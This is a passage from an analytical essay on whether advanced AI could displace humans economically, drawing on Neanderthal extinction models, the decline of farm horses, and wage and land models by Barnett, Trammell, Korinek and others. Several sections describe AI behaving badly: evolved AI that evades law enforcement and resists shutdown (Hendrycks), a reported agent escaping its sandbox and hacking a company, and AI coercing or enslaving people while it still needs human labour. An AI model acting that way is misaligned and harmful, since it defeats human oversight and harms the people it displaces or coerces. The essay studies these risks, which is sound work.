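dN/dt = N(F − β)

dC/dt = C(F − sβ)

Neanderthals die at rate β and modern humans at rate sβ, where s is a little below 1. In Lotka–Volterra terms, both overlaps equal 1, so coexistence is impossible. The ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans shrinks exponentially at the rate β(1 − s), and Flores takes 1/(β(1 − s)) as the time to extinction. With lifespans of 30 to 40 years and an extinction that took 5,000 to 10,000 years, s is between 0.992 and 0.997, so the death rates differ by less than 1%.

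That difference is too small, because over the time Flores uses, the ratio of Neanderthals to newcomers falls only to 37% of its starting value. If Neanderthals began with ten times as many people as the newcomers and ended with a thousandth as many, the ratio fell ten-thousandfold, which would take about nine times as long. For that to happen within 5,000 years, the death rates must have differed by around 6%, which is still too little for anyone alive at the time to have noticed.

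In other simulations, small disadvantages also drove the Neanderthals to extinction. As Roberts and Bricher recount, the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow ran more than 300 trials in 1989, varying the starting populations, growth rates, strength of competition and chance of contact. Neanderthals almost always died out within 2,500 to 7,500 years of contact, and few combinations let both populations survive for long. In a second model, from 2000, a Neanderthal death rate about 2% higher was enough to cause extinction within 1,000 to 7,500 years. But in the 1989 model, contact always harmed the Neanderthals, and Zubrow didn't reveal the equations.

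The climate physicist Axel Timmermann built a much more detailed simulation for *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). In it, Neanderthals and modern humans compete for the same food, and a small fraction interbreed, as temperature, rainfall and vegetation change across an ice-age landscape. According to Timmermann's institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, each of these processes can be switched on or off. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic pace only if modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. This fits Tilman's rule, although the advantage had to be bigger than the one Zubrow needed.

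Competition may not have been the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that a population as small as the Neanderthals' could have died out from inbreeding, bad luck and the difficulty of finding mates, even if modern humans had no advantage. In the model in *Living on the edge*, survival among the youngest children had to fall by only 0.4% for Neanderthals to die out in 10,000 years, and by less than 1.5% for them to die out in under 2,000. Roberts and Bricher ran four simulations, each based on a different explanation, and the Neanderthals died out at the right time in all four, so matching the date is weak evidence for any particular cause.

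Inbreeding would threaten the world's eight billion people only if displacement had already reduced them to a remnant. A model that Gilpin and colleagues published in 2016 is more applicable to AI. In the model, a population's carrying capacity rises with its level of culture, such as its tools and clothing, so a small group of newcomers can drive out a much larger resident population, particularly if the newcomers learn much faster. Like the newcomers, AI would start at a disadvantage, with far less physical industry than humans have, and could raise its carrying capacity by learning.

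### How much is left for wild mammals

Humans have been the stronger competitor for thousands of years. As a result, humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals on Earth, according to Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*.

The total weight of large land mammals, including humans and livestock, has also risen. Measured by the carbon in their bodies, it went from an estimated 40 million tonnes before the great extinctions of the ice age to about 170 million today, according to Bar-On and colleagues' 2018 census of life on Earth, the usual source for these figures. If humans and livestock make up 96% of today's total, wild mammals have at most 7 million tonnes, about a sixth of what they had.

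Bar-On and colleagues warn that the starting figure is very hard to estimate, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite the figure have mostly ignored this warning. If there used to be more wild herbivores than the estimate assumes, their decline was steeper and the growth in the total was smaller. More recently, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* measured how much body weight moves and how far, but its estimate for wild land animals could be off by a factor of three.

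Hunting as well as farming reduced wild mammals, so this is not a clean test of the competition equations. It still gives reason to doubt that a much bigger economy with AI must leave more for everyone. Farming greatly raised the total weight of mammals the land could support, yet wild mammals ended up with less in absolute terms because the farmers decided which animals would eat. Most wild species have survived, but many live mainly where people have little use for the land.

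### Would natural selection make AI compete harder?

In the competition equations, a machine's overlap with humans is constant. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a reason to expect it to grow. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires DNA. AI systems already differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers and rivals copy the successful ones.

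Hendrycks then argues that the variants which spread fastest will tend to be selfish, that is, to increase their own numbers or influence at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off also outlasts one that is easy to switch off. Generations of AI could be very short, too. Hendrycks conservatively estimates that AI could think a million times faster than people, so one second for a person would be like 11 days for the AI.

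Evolution has produced plenty of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that its usual causes would protect humans. Animals return favours, but AI would gain little from trading favours with people once it outperformed them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, and this behaviour spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion that it wouldn't protect humans still holds, because humans and AI are hardly related. Groups whose members help each other can beat groups whose members don't, but a group of AI systems that supported humans would lose to one that didn't, unless the humans contributed something. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which condenses the argument, says that "AIs will simply be more fit than humans."

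If Hendrycks is right, humans can't rely on machines continuing to leave farmland alone. Suppose machines cover the two-thirds of the world's land that isn't farms or pasture, and 99 in 100 of them then stop spreading. If the rest keep doubling every year, they will need all the farms and pasture within six years. Ignoring the limit brings hardly any advantage until the other land runs out, so decades of machines leaving farmland alone before then would be weak evidence of what happens afterwards.

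### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people design AI. They point out that a process can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions without much resembling evolution in the wild. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and companies borrow ideas from each other's systems. Above all, people choose which systems to keep, as breeders do with dogs, and they can choose obedient ones. Fierce competition between breeders doesn't make dogs more ruthless. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it went feral, meaning it reproduced and competed without human supervision.

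Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, draw much the same line, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. The dispute is over how easily one could turn into the other. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that today's AI has always been fully domesticated, and that a chatbot has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its survival doesn't depend on whether the deception works. One reader objected that an agent running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of its sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is a bad sign for domestication, although escaping is not the same as reproducing. The two sides favor similar policies. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction, according to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, and Boudry supports a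 ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Hintze's experiments give some idea of how far off feral evolution is. In one, a small language model writes out a short program that builds and trains its successor, which must then write out the same program. Copying mistakes act as mutations. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and the rest had mutations that broke them. When Hintze added comments, which have no effect when the program runs, a harmless mutation passed down to the next two generations. In other experiments, selection improved the models. Five of nine leading AI models wrote a working replicator of this kind. But for a large model, reproducing by teaching a successor is still too difficult and expensive.

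A large model can copy its own file instead. The copies are exact, so Hintze concludes that a model which reproduces this way doesn't evolve. That weakens Hendrycks's argument. It doesn't improve the outcome for humans in the competition equations, though, because those equations don't include mutation and identical machines take up as much land as varied ones.

Domesticating a population doesn't necessarily stop it from displacing others. Cattle are docile towards their owners, but their pastures still displaced wild animals such as bison and aurochs. Similarly, obedience might make an AI takeover much less likely, but obedient AI could still cause displacement if the people it obeyed wanted more land for it.

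### Different resources, and human owners

Machines could also run on resources that humans don't need. They can work in deserts, at sea and eventually in space, where their resource use overlaps less with that of humans. At present, though, companies tend to build data centres near power lines and water supplies that people also use. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes data centres in Virginia replacing cornfields and competing with people and animals for water and energy.

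Moving machines to the desert or into space helps people only if the overlap between the resources each uses shrinks faster than the number of machines grows. Machines in the Sahara would still warm the air that everyone shares.

The remaining objection is that the equations treat machines as a rival population when they may be somebody's property. A farmer who buys tractors is not displaced by them, though the farmer's horses may be. If people own the machines, the machines' output can feed them, and a hungry owner can switch some machines off. Overlap could then be negative for everyone, provided that everyone owned enough.

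Ownership protects only the owners, as on the island where fifty families leased out all the farmland. For everyone else, machines that a neighbour controls use up just as much land as machines that nobody controls.

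## Would AI hire humans, force them to work or do without them?

People who own no land or machines live mainly by selling their work. Whether they could still do so alongside more capable AI depends on whether a year of their work is worth more than a year of food, shelter and child-raising. If it is, AI systems, or the people who own them, have a reason to keep them working. They might pay a wage, or they might use force and pay only for upkeep. If the work is worth less than the upkeep, they would lose money either way. Most American farm horses disappeared after tractors made their work worth less than their upkeep.

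### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it would give up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would, and even a country that is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something.

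Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of these tasks. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia gains because it makes the 30 extra buns in 8 hours, whereas making the 15 hot dogs itself would take 9.

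Trade makes both countries better off, but it doesn't guarantee that both survive. Suppose Sylvania's people need at least 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to live, and can work at most 40 hours. Getting that food takes 50 hours of work without trade and 45 with it, so they starve either way.

Suppose Freedonia is so large that it makes both goods for itself and its production times set their relative price. A hot dog takes Freedonia 36 minutes and a bun 16, so a hot dog trades for 2.25 buns. An hour of Sylvanian work makes one hot dog, which is worth 36 minutes of Freedonian work. If Freedonia then becomes a thousand times as productive at both, as an AI economy might, the same Sylvanian hour is worth only about two seconds of Freedonian work. It still buys 2.25 buns, so the Sylvanians are no poorer, although their work is now insignificant next to Freedonia's.

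This result is reassuring only because labour is the only input in the example. Real hot dogs need pigs and wheat, which need land. If Freedonia can put Sylvania's land to a more valuable use, Sylvanians who rent may lose it, and without meat or flour their labour produces no hot dogs. Yudkowsky points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

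### One worker or twenty servers

Binder's figures allow a rough estimate. The land that feeds one person could instead power 20 AI servers. If each server does only as much work in a year as one person, which is a pessimistic assumption for AI, and three-quarters of the servers' earnings go on chips, panels and repairs, their owner can pay up to the value of five people's work in rent for the plot each year.

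The worker also produces one unit a year, and employers will pay one unit for it because a server does the same work for that price. But the land that grows the worker's food now rents for 5 units. The worker has a job and the employer isn't cheating, but the wage buys only a fifth of the food the worker needs. The worker can still use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it doesn't raise the wage to 5 units.

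Rents would reach this level only after machines had filled the empty land, since nobody would pay 5 units for a wheat field while there was free desert for solar panels. Better farming could also help the worker afford food. If a person's food took a tenth as much land, the rent would fall to half a unit, and the worker could eat and have something left over. But if each server then did ten times as much work, and hardware still took three-quarters of the earnings, the rent on the smaller plot would return to 5 units. Binder's mid-range estimate of a server's output is more than ten times higher still, so farming would have to improve far more to keep up.

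### What happened to horses

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. That number fell to 14.5 million by 1940, 7.8 million by 1950 and 3.3 million by 1958, a drop of 87% in 38 years. Tractors increased from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

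Tractors replaced horses and mules without being a hundred times better. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost per acre by up to half for certain jobs. A horse also has to eat on days when it doesn't work. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days a year.

Much of the early decline in horse numbers probably happened because farmers stopped breeding replacements. Slaughter may have played a smaller part at first than the usual talk of glue factories suggests. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food, 6% of that year's fall in numbers. The share reached 49% in 1956, when most of the meat went to dogs and cats. These figures exclude other slaughterhouses. The subsistence cost has to include raising the next generation,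 because a population can shrink to almost nothing without anyone killing its healthy members.

People differ from horses in ways that might matter. They can vote, own property and refuse a job. One economic argument is that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, which left horses nothing to specialise in. AI might be a thousand times better than people at programming but only twice as good at teaching the piano, so people could specialise in work where its advantage is smaller. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools to become more productive.

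The history of horses doesn't support this argument very well. A horse could find its own way home, live on grass, recover from injuries and produce more horses, and no engine could do any of that. Farmers still bought tractors, because they needed fields ploughed and tractors did it more cheaply. More capable AI can also use tools, including tractors, so a tool raises a person's wage only if AI can't use it for less.

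### Could scarce computing power keep people employed?

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case for human work in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs if computing power is limited. Suppose a gigaflop of computing power could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth $200. If the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment gives up $1,000. So the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

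The example works as long as nobody can make more gigaflops. If chip factories can make another for $50, the owner runs both an engineer and a doctor. Competition then brings the price of the AI appointment down towards $50. The human appointment is a fifth as good, so patients won't pay much more than $10 for it.

Smith anticipates the objection that computing will get cheap. Smith's reply is that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants to spend more on AI's best uses, so diverting computing power to anything else means giving up more and more value. This seems right if the supply of computing power grows too slowly to meet demand. But if supply can grow whenever adding more is profitable, the price of computing can't stay far above the cost of adding more. As evidence that supply will stay tight, Smith cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles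 every four years.

More recent figures, however, suggest that computing power may not stay scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. Running around the clock, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million people working 40 hours a week. The world has more than three billion workers, so by that measure computing power will still be scarce in 2027. But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so people can't rely on that scarcity to support their wages for a lifetime.

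Smith's argument is also much more conditional than its title. Smith agrees that if energy is the only limit on making more AI, starving people to run it "could make economic sense", because people need energy too. In the 2026 introduction, Smith says the real danger is AI using up the land and energy people need, and recommends legal limits on data centres. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the original essay, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world with strong AI. Smith and the critics therefore agree about what happens if AI can bid for land and energy without limit.

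They disagree more about whether anybody would let it happen. Smith expects governments to step in before people starve. But the essay also mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Growing cash crops is thought to have made it worse. Markets sent local resources to richer buyers far away, and the government at the time didn't prevent it.

### What the models say about wages

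Matthew Barnett makes the case against Smith in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. Under competition, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L.

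Suppose that labour receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%, and that AI multiplies the effective number of workers by a thousand. If capital stays the same, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold and wages only halve. Doubling the level of technology would then return wages to their original level. So if we consider only average purchasing power, a shortage of land is a slow-acting threat.

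It acts much faster on anyone who has to buy food. Rent per hectare rises in step with output, about 500-fold, so a wage that has halved rents a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling A doesn't help, because it doubles rents too. If a worker's food still takes as much land to grow as it does now, the worker would starve, even though a halved wage hardly looks alarming.

Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up, possibly for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages fall towards the cost of maintaining the cheapest worker. When all workers were human, that cost put a floor under wages, because starvation reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. With AI in the workforce, the floor is the cost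 of running an AI, and people can starve without pushing wages back up. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These probabilities are guesses, but the argument that wages will eventually fall is sound if land and energy run short.

The economist Philip Trammell shows how much depends on that condition. Full automation lowers labour's share of income in almost any model, but total income grows, so wages can rise or fall. The table gives a worker's wage under three of Trammell's formulas, with L set at 1 and the technology terms left out.

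| Machines per worker | People still add something machines lack: Y = (√K + √L)² | Machines replace people exactly: Y = K + L | Machines replace people and crowd them: Y = √(K + L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.005 |

Exact replacement alone leaves wages where they were. Wages collapse only in the last column, where each extra machine leaves less land and other natural resources for everybody else. Trammell thinks this effect is weak now because natural resources earn only a small share of income, but doesn't claim that it would stay weak in a much larger economy. In the comments, Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions in the Epoch AI essay.

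Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. Investment shifts from tools for people to machines that work alone. For example, a builder starts buying driverless excavators, and the former drivers are left with shovels. If the technology for machines that work alone improves much faster than the technology that helps workers, wages fall towards zero.

In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse suddenly. As long as a few essential jobs still need people, every improvement in the rest of the economy makes those people's work more valuable. When machines take over the last of these jobs, human work suddenly stops being scarce. An earlier model by Korinek and Suh also estimated where wages would settle, but Trammell found that the estimate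 depended on an arbitrary mathematical choice, and Korinek agreed that nothing in particular justified it. The sudden drop seems better supported than any estimate of how far wages would fall.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but bleaker about how much human work will matter to the economy. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker's pay settles at the price of the computing power needed to do the same job. If the replacement costs $3 an hour to run, nobody will pay the worker $4. People may keep some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, because automating them isn't worth the computing power, but these jobs pay less than that power would cost. As computing grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with at most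 10¹⁸ for a human brain. At that level, all human work combined would earn less than a billionth of a billionth of the world's income.

Restrepo argues that total wages would still be higher than before AI. The proof imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to. Workers would move there if it paid more, so wages in the AI economy couldn't stay below their old level. But the zone would need farmland, and Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because wages and income from land would still rise combined. But workers who own no land would get none of the income from it, so they could still end up poorer.

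People would not necessarily starve if wages fell below subsistence. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse but most people will become far better off, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. That may be true of people who have investments or a government willing to support them.

### When forced labour pays

Everything so far has assumed that people are free to turn down a bad offer. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's theory depends on this. England and Portugal both gain from trade because either would refuse a deal that left it worse off than it would be without trade. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal and told everyone there what to make, giving each country the work it was relatively best at would still increase total output. But the Portuguese would get whatever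 the dictator chose to give them, and the dictator might take their land, their labour or both.

Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, final version 1970) asked when it is more profitable to force people to work than to hire them. Domar argued that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working, but never all three. Where land is free, peasants can farm for themselves and keep everything they grow. A landowner who wants to hire them has to pay at least as much, which leaves nothing over, so the landowner can live off their work only by stopping them from leaving.

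Domar based the idea on Russia. From the late 1400s, the state paid its growing army by giving soldiers estates. After it began conquering the Volga region in 1552, peasants left for the better soil there, leaving the soldiers with land but nobody to farm it. Russian peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a century later. But where population growth makes land scarce, wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker then costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble, so landowners have no reason to own people.

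Slavery can be profitable for an owner even if slaves work less well than free people. According to Domar, an owner gains from freeing slaves only if a free worker's extra output is worth more than the extra cost of paying a wage. Slavery can therefore survive for a long time in an economy that would produce more without it.

The Black Death is a problem for the theory. It killed so many people after 1348 that labour became scarce and land plentiful, yet, as Domar admits, serfdom didn't return in England. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, some historians argue that the shortage made serfdom decline, because empty farms gave peasants somewhere better to go.

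Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, fit both effects into one model. An employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, which they call "guns" but which also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who refuses the job gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the best alternative and g is the harm the employer can do before the worker gets away. The more harm the employer can threaten, the worse the terms a worker will accept. If a worker's effort succeeds with probability a, the best amount of coercion satisfies

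χ′(g) = a/η

where η is how expensive coercion is in general and χ′(g) is how fast its cost climbs as the employer uses more. In a simple case where χ(g) = g²/2, this becomes g = a/η. With η at 0.1, an employer uses 9 units of coercion on a worker who succeeds 90% of the time, but only 3 on one who succeeds 30% of the time. The employer pays for success, so threats that lower the pay save more money when the worker succeeds often.

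In the model, coercion increases when the price of what workers produce rises and decreases when workers have better alternatives. A labour shortage raises that price and also improves workers' alternatives, so it can lead to more coercion or less. The price effect may have been stronger in Russia, while the effect of better alternatives may have been stronger in England.

Employers can also worsen workers' alternatives. After emancipation in 1838, plantation owners in 14 British sugar islands in the West Indies lobbied for laws to evict and jail small farmers squatting on land, according to *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* by Dippel, Greif and Trefler. Workers were legally free, but those without a plot of their own found it harder to turn down plantation work.

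### While AI still needs human hands

AI may learn to design a factory, order the parts and manage the site long before robots can do the wiring. During that period, AI systems or their owners would need many people for physical work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a similar stage, in which all the workers AI replaces move into building more AI. If demand is strong and people can choose freely between employers, wages for manual work could rise a lot.

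The same conditions could make forced labour tempting. The products of manual work would be valuable, which encourages coercion in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Workers' alternatives might be poor, since AI would already have taken the office jobs and perhaps much of the land. Coercion would also be cheaper than ever, because AI could watch every worker day and night through cameras and phones, whereas slaveholders in the 1800s had to pay overseers, who slept, took bribes and sometimes looked away.

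This is the best case for expecting enslavement, and people who dismiss the idea as science fiction tend to underestimate it. It requires only that an AI have the power to use force before it has good robots, even if the AI bears no malice. Human owners of obedient AI could also enslave people this way. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that if people really could produce more with a patch of sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to do so. Butler's letter predicted a gentler servitude for much the same reason.

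Forced labour works badly for some of the jobs AI would most need done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coercion is common in low-skill work where effort matters most, and rare in work that requires care or skills specific to the employer. A miner's output is easy to measure, but a frightened technician can ruin a batch of chips, and it may take weeks to find out why.

The table below applies Domar's calculation to two such workers, using invented figures in thousands of dollars a year. A forced worker costs 15, with 10 for upkeep and 5 for guards and surveillance.

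| Worker | Employer's profit from free labour | Employer's profit from forced labour | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, before robots | 40 − 30 = 10 | 30 − 15 = 15 | Force |
| Chip technician, before robots | 100 − 60 = 40 | 40 − 15 = 25 | Wages |
| Miner, once a robot does the job for 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 1.5 − 15 = −13.5 | Neither |

In the last row, the miner's work is worth only 2, because a robot can do it for 2. A free miner's wage is 10, just enough to live on, so nobody would pay for either a free miner or guards.

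This stage might also be short. If a robot pays for itself in six weeks, as Binder estimates, there would be a strong incentive to replace people as soon as robots were good enough. An AI that expected to replace its workers within five years would have no economic reason to feed children, who take nearly twenty years to become useful. It might keep its adult workers alive without meeting their full subsistence cost, which includes raising children, as farmers did with horses they worked but didn't breed.

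### Once robots are cheaper

If a robot works around the clock and a slave works twelve hours a day, growing the slave's food takes about 480 times as much land per hour of work as powering the robot with solar panels. Making robots also takes resources, but so does raising and guarding people, so by then forced labour would waste land.

In Domar's account of how slavery ends, landowners could let their slaves go because free workers had become nearly as cheap, and those workers could still just about live on their wages. When robots do the work for less than the cost of a person's food, an AI might release its slaves because they aren't worth keeping, but nobody would then pay them enough to eat.

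Owners don't always choose the most profitable arrangement, though. Domar mentions that in the early 1800s a Russian landowner's social standing still depended more on the number of male serfs he owned than on the size of his estate. Labour had probably stopped being scarce long before then. Human rulers with AI-run police might want human servants for similar reasons. It is harder to see why an AI would, unless it had somehow come to value status.

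A weaker species can remain numerous when a stronger one benefits from keeping it. Cattle, pigs and sheep, together with humans, make up nearly all the mammals on Earth by weight. People feed these animals because their milk and meat are worth more than the fodder. Farmers kept horses mainly to pull things, so engines could replace them. Nobody has yet found a way to make steak without cattle that is cheap and good enough to replace them.

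People could survive the way cattle do only if they supplied something that AI wants and can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Ordinary work wouldn't qualify, because more capable AI by definition does nearly all of it better or for less. An AI might want people as research subjects or for their unpredictable ideas, but it would probably need thousands of them rather than billions. It would also decide how they lived and when they died, and farm animals do badly on both counts.

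USDA's *Horses and Mules* counted just under 3 million horses on farms in 1959. Horse numbers reached their low point in the 1970s and have slowly risen since, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. Hardly any of today's horses pull a plough. Most are alive because people like to ride them, race them or have them around.

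## If humans and AI must buy the same land and energy, who ends up with them?

Farm horses owned no land, so they had no other means of support when their work became worth less than their feed. Many people do own land, and anyone who owns enough of it can live without a job. If courts keep enforcing property rights for people, companies and AI systems, land and energy will change hands only when their owners sell. Humans could still lose them if enough people sold to buyers who never sold anything back.

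### A model with two populations

Economists usually treat people as the ones an economy exists for, and machines as equipment. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats them alike. Both absorb resources to keep going, both supply labour, and both multiply if they get more than they need. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," as Korinek put it to the Darden School of Business, and in economic terms the two serve the same purpose. From one period to the next,

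L′ = G(x) × L

L is the number of humans or machines now, L′ is the number in the next period, and x is the amount of resources each one gets. G is above 1 if x exceeds the subsistence cost and below 1 if x is below it.

Humans and machines work with a fixed amount of land, T, and together they produce

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how much work each human or machine does. Human and machine work are added together because a machine can replace a human at any job. As in Barnett's wage formula, landowners receive a share α of output as rent, and workers earn what one more of their kind would add to output.

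Suppose α = 0.5, T = Aₕ = 1, and each human and each machine needs 1 unit of output per period. With no machines, output is the square root of the human population, Lₕ. The population stops growing when output just covers everyone's needs, which happens at Lₕ = 1, where one unit can stand for ten billion people. Half of each person's income comes from work and half from rent.

Now add machines that do eight times as much work as a human for the same upkeep, so Aₘ is 8, and suppose that humans own all the land. One more machine adds 4/Y to output. People keep building machines as long as this is more than the machine's upkeep of 1, so they stop when Y is 4. Output of 4 requires 16 units of work, which gives two equations:

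Lₕ + 8Lₘ = 16

Lₕ + Lₘ = 4

The solution is about 1.7 machines and 2.3 humans. The machines more than double the number of people the land can support. But a human's work earns 0.125, an eighth of what a human needs, and the rest comes from rent, so anyone without land starves even though humans as a group own everything.

Machines help humans in this example only if Aₘ is above 2. Below that, running a machine uses up more than the machine adds. Korinek offers two readings of the case in which humans own all the land: either they own the machines too, or the machines are "emancipated but broke" and spend their whole wage on their own upkeep. The numbers are the same either way because humans collect the rent in both.

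If machines own some of the land, their rent pays for more machines, and the extra machines push wages down further.

| Humans' share of the land | Humans | Machines | Output | A human's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no machines | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| All | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| Half | 1.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 0.08 |
| 27% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.07 |
| A tenth | 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 0.07 |
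| None | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.06 |

Humans need a little over a quarter of the land to be as numerous as they were before the machines. In the last row, the machines produce 8 units and use all 8 themselves, and output is higher than in any other row. This is also a counterexample to the common argument that an economy needs human customers.

Everyone in the table lives at bare subsistence, because the population grows until nothing is left over. But people today have fewer children than they could feed. If humans owned all the land and kept their population at 1, each would have an income of about 2.1, more than twice what they need.

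### What would let humans survive in the long run?

In a more general version of the model with many goods, Korinek lets machines keep improving. Human wages and the human population then both fall towards zero, a result Korinek calls the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population". The result fails if any one of three exceptions applies. Korinek states both the result and the exceptions without proof.

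Humans survive if machines have no property rights. Machines then get only their upkeep, as in the second row of the table, and every improvement to them raises the rent humans collect.

Humans also survive if AI has no use for any of the scarce resources used to make human goods. In the competition equations, this would mean a resource overlap of zero, which is a demanding condition. AI might stop wanting farmland if it found better sites elsewhere, but it would also have to stop wanting the energy and water.

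The remaining exception is a case where AI needs something that only human labour can produce. Wages would then rise as machines multiplied, as they do for the last few essential jobs before full automation. They would rise only until AI found a substitute.

The worked example suggests that humans could also survive by holding a fixed share of the land that they cannot sell. Suppose they keep a tenth of it while machines become ten times as productive, so that Aₘ rises from 8 to 80. The human population grows from 0.4 to 3.8, because output has grown about tenfold and a tenth of the land still earns a tenth of the rent. Human work is worth almost nothing by then, but people live on the rent instead.

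This result is a little too optimistic because the example has only one good. In it, better machines make food cheaper along with everything else, so rent from the same field feeds more people over time. If growing a person's food always took the same amount of land, a tenth of today's farmland and pasture would feed about 800 million people however capable the machines became, which is far fewer than eight billion but well above zero. Korinek's list seems to leave this case out because machines with property rights would keep buying land, and people would keep selling it.

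### Why people would sell

Korinek and Stiglitz say humans would be tempted to sell because AI systems may be more patient and may earn more from the same land.

Land is worth more to a more patient owner. Suppose a field brings in $1,000 a year forever. Someone with a discount rate of 5% values it at $1,000 / 0.05, or $20,000, while an AI with a discount rate of 1% values it at $100,000. If the AI offers $50,000, both sides expect to gain from the sale, and the seller may be right. But if the seller spends the money, their grandchildren will inherit neither the field nor the proceeds.

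An AI's ability to earn more from the land is a weaker reason for people to sell it. If solar panels on the field would earn five times as much as wheat, the owner could lease it to an AI for more rent than wheat would support and still own it. People would need to sell for this reason only if they couldn't lease the land.

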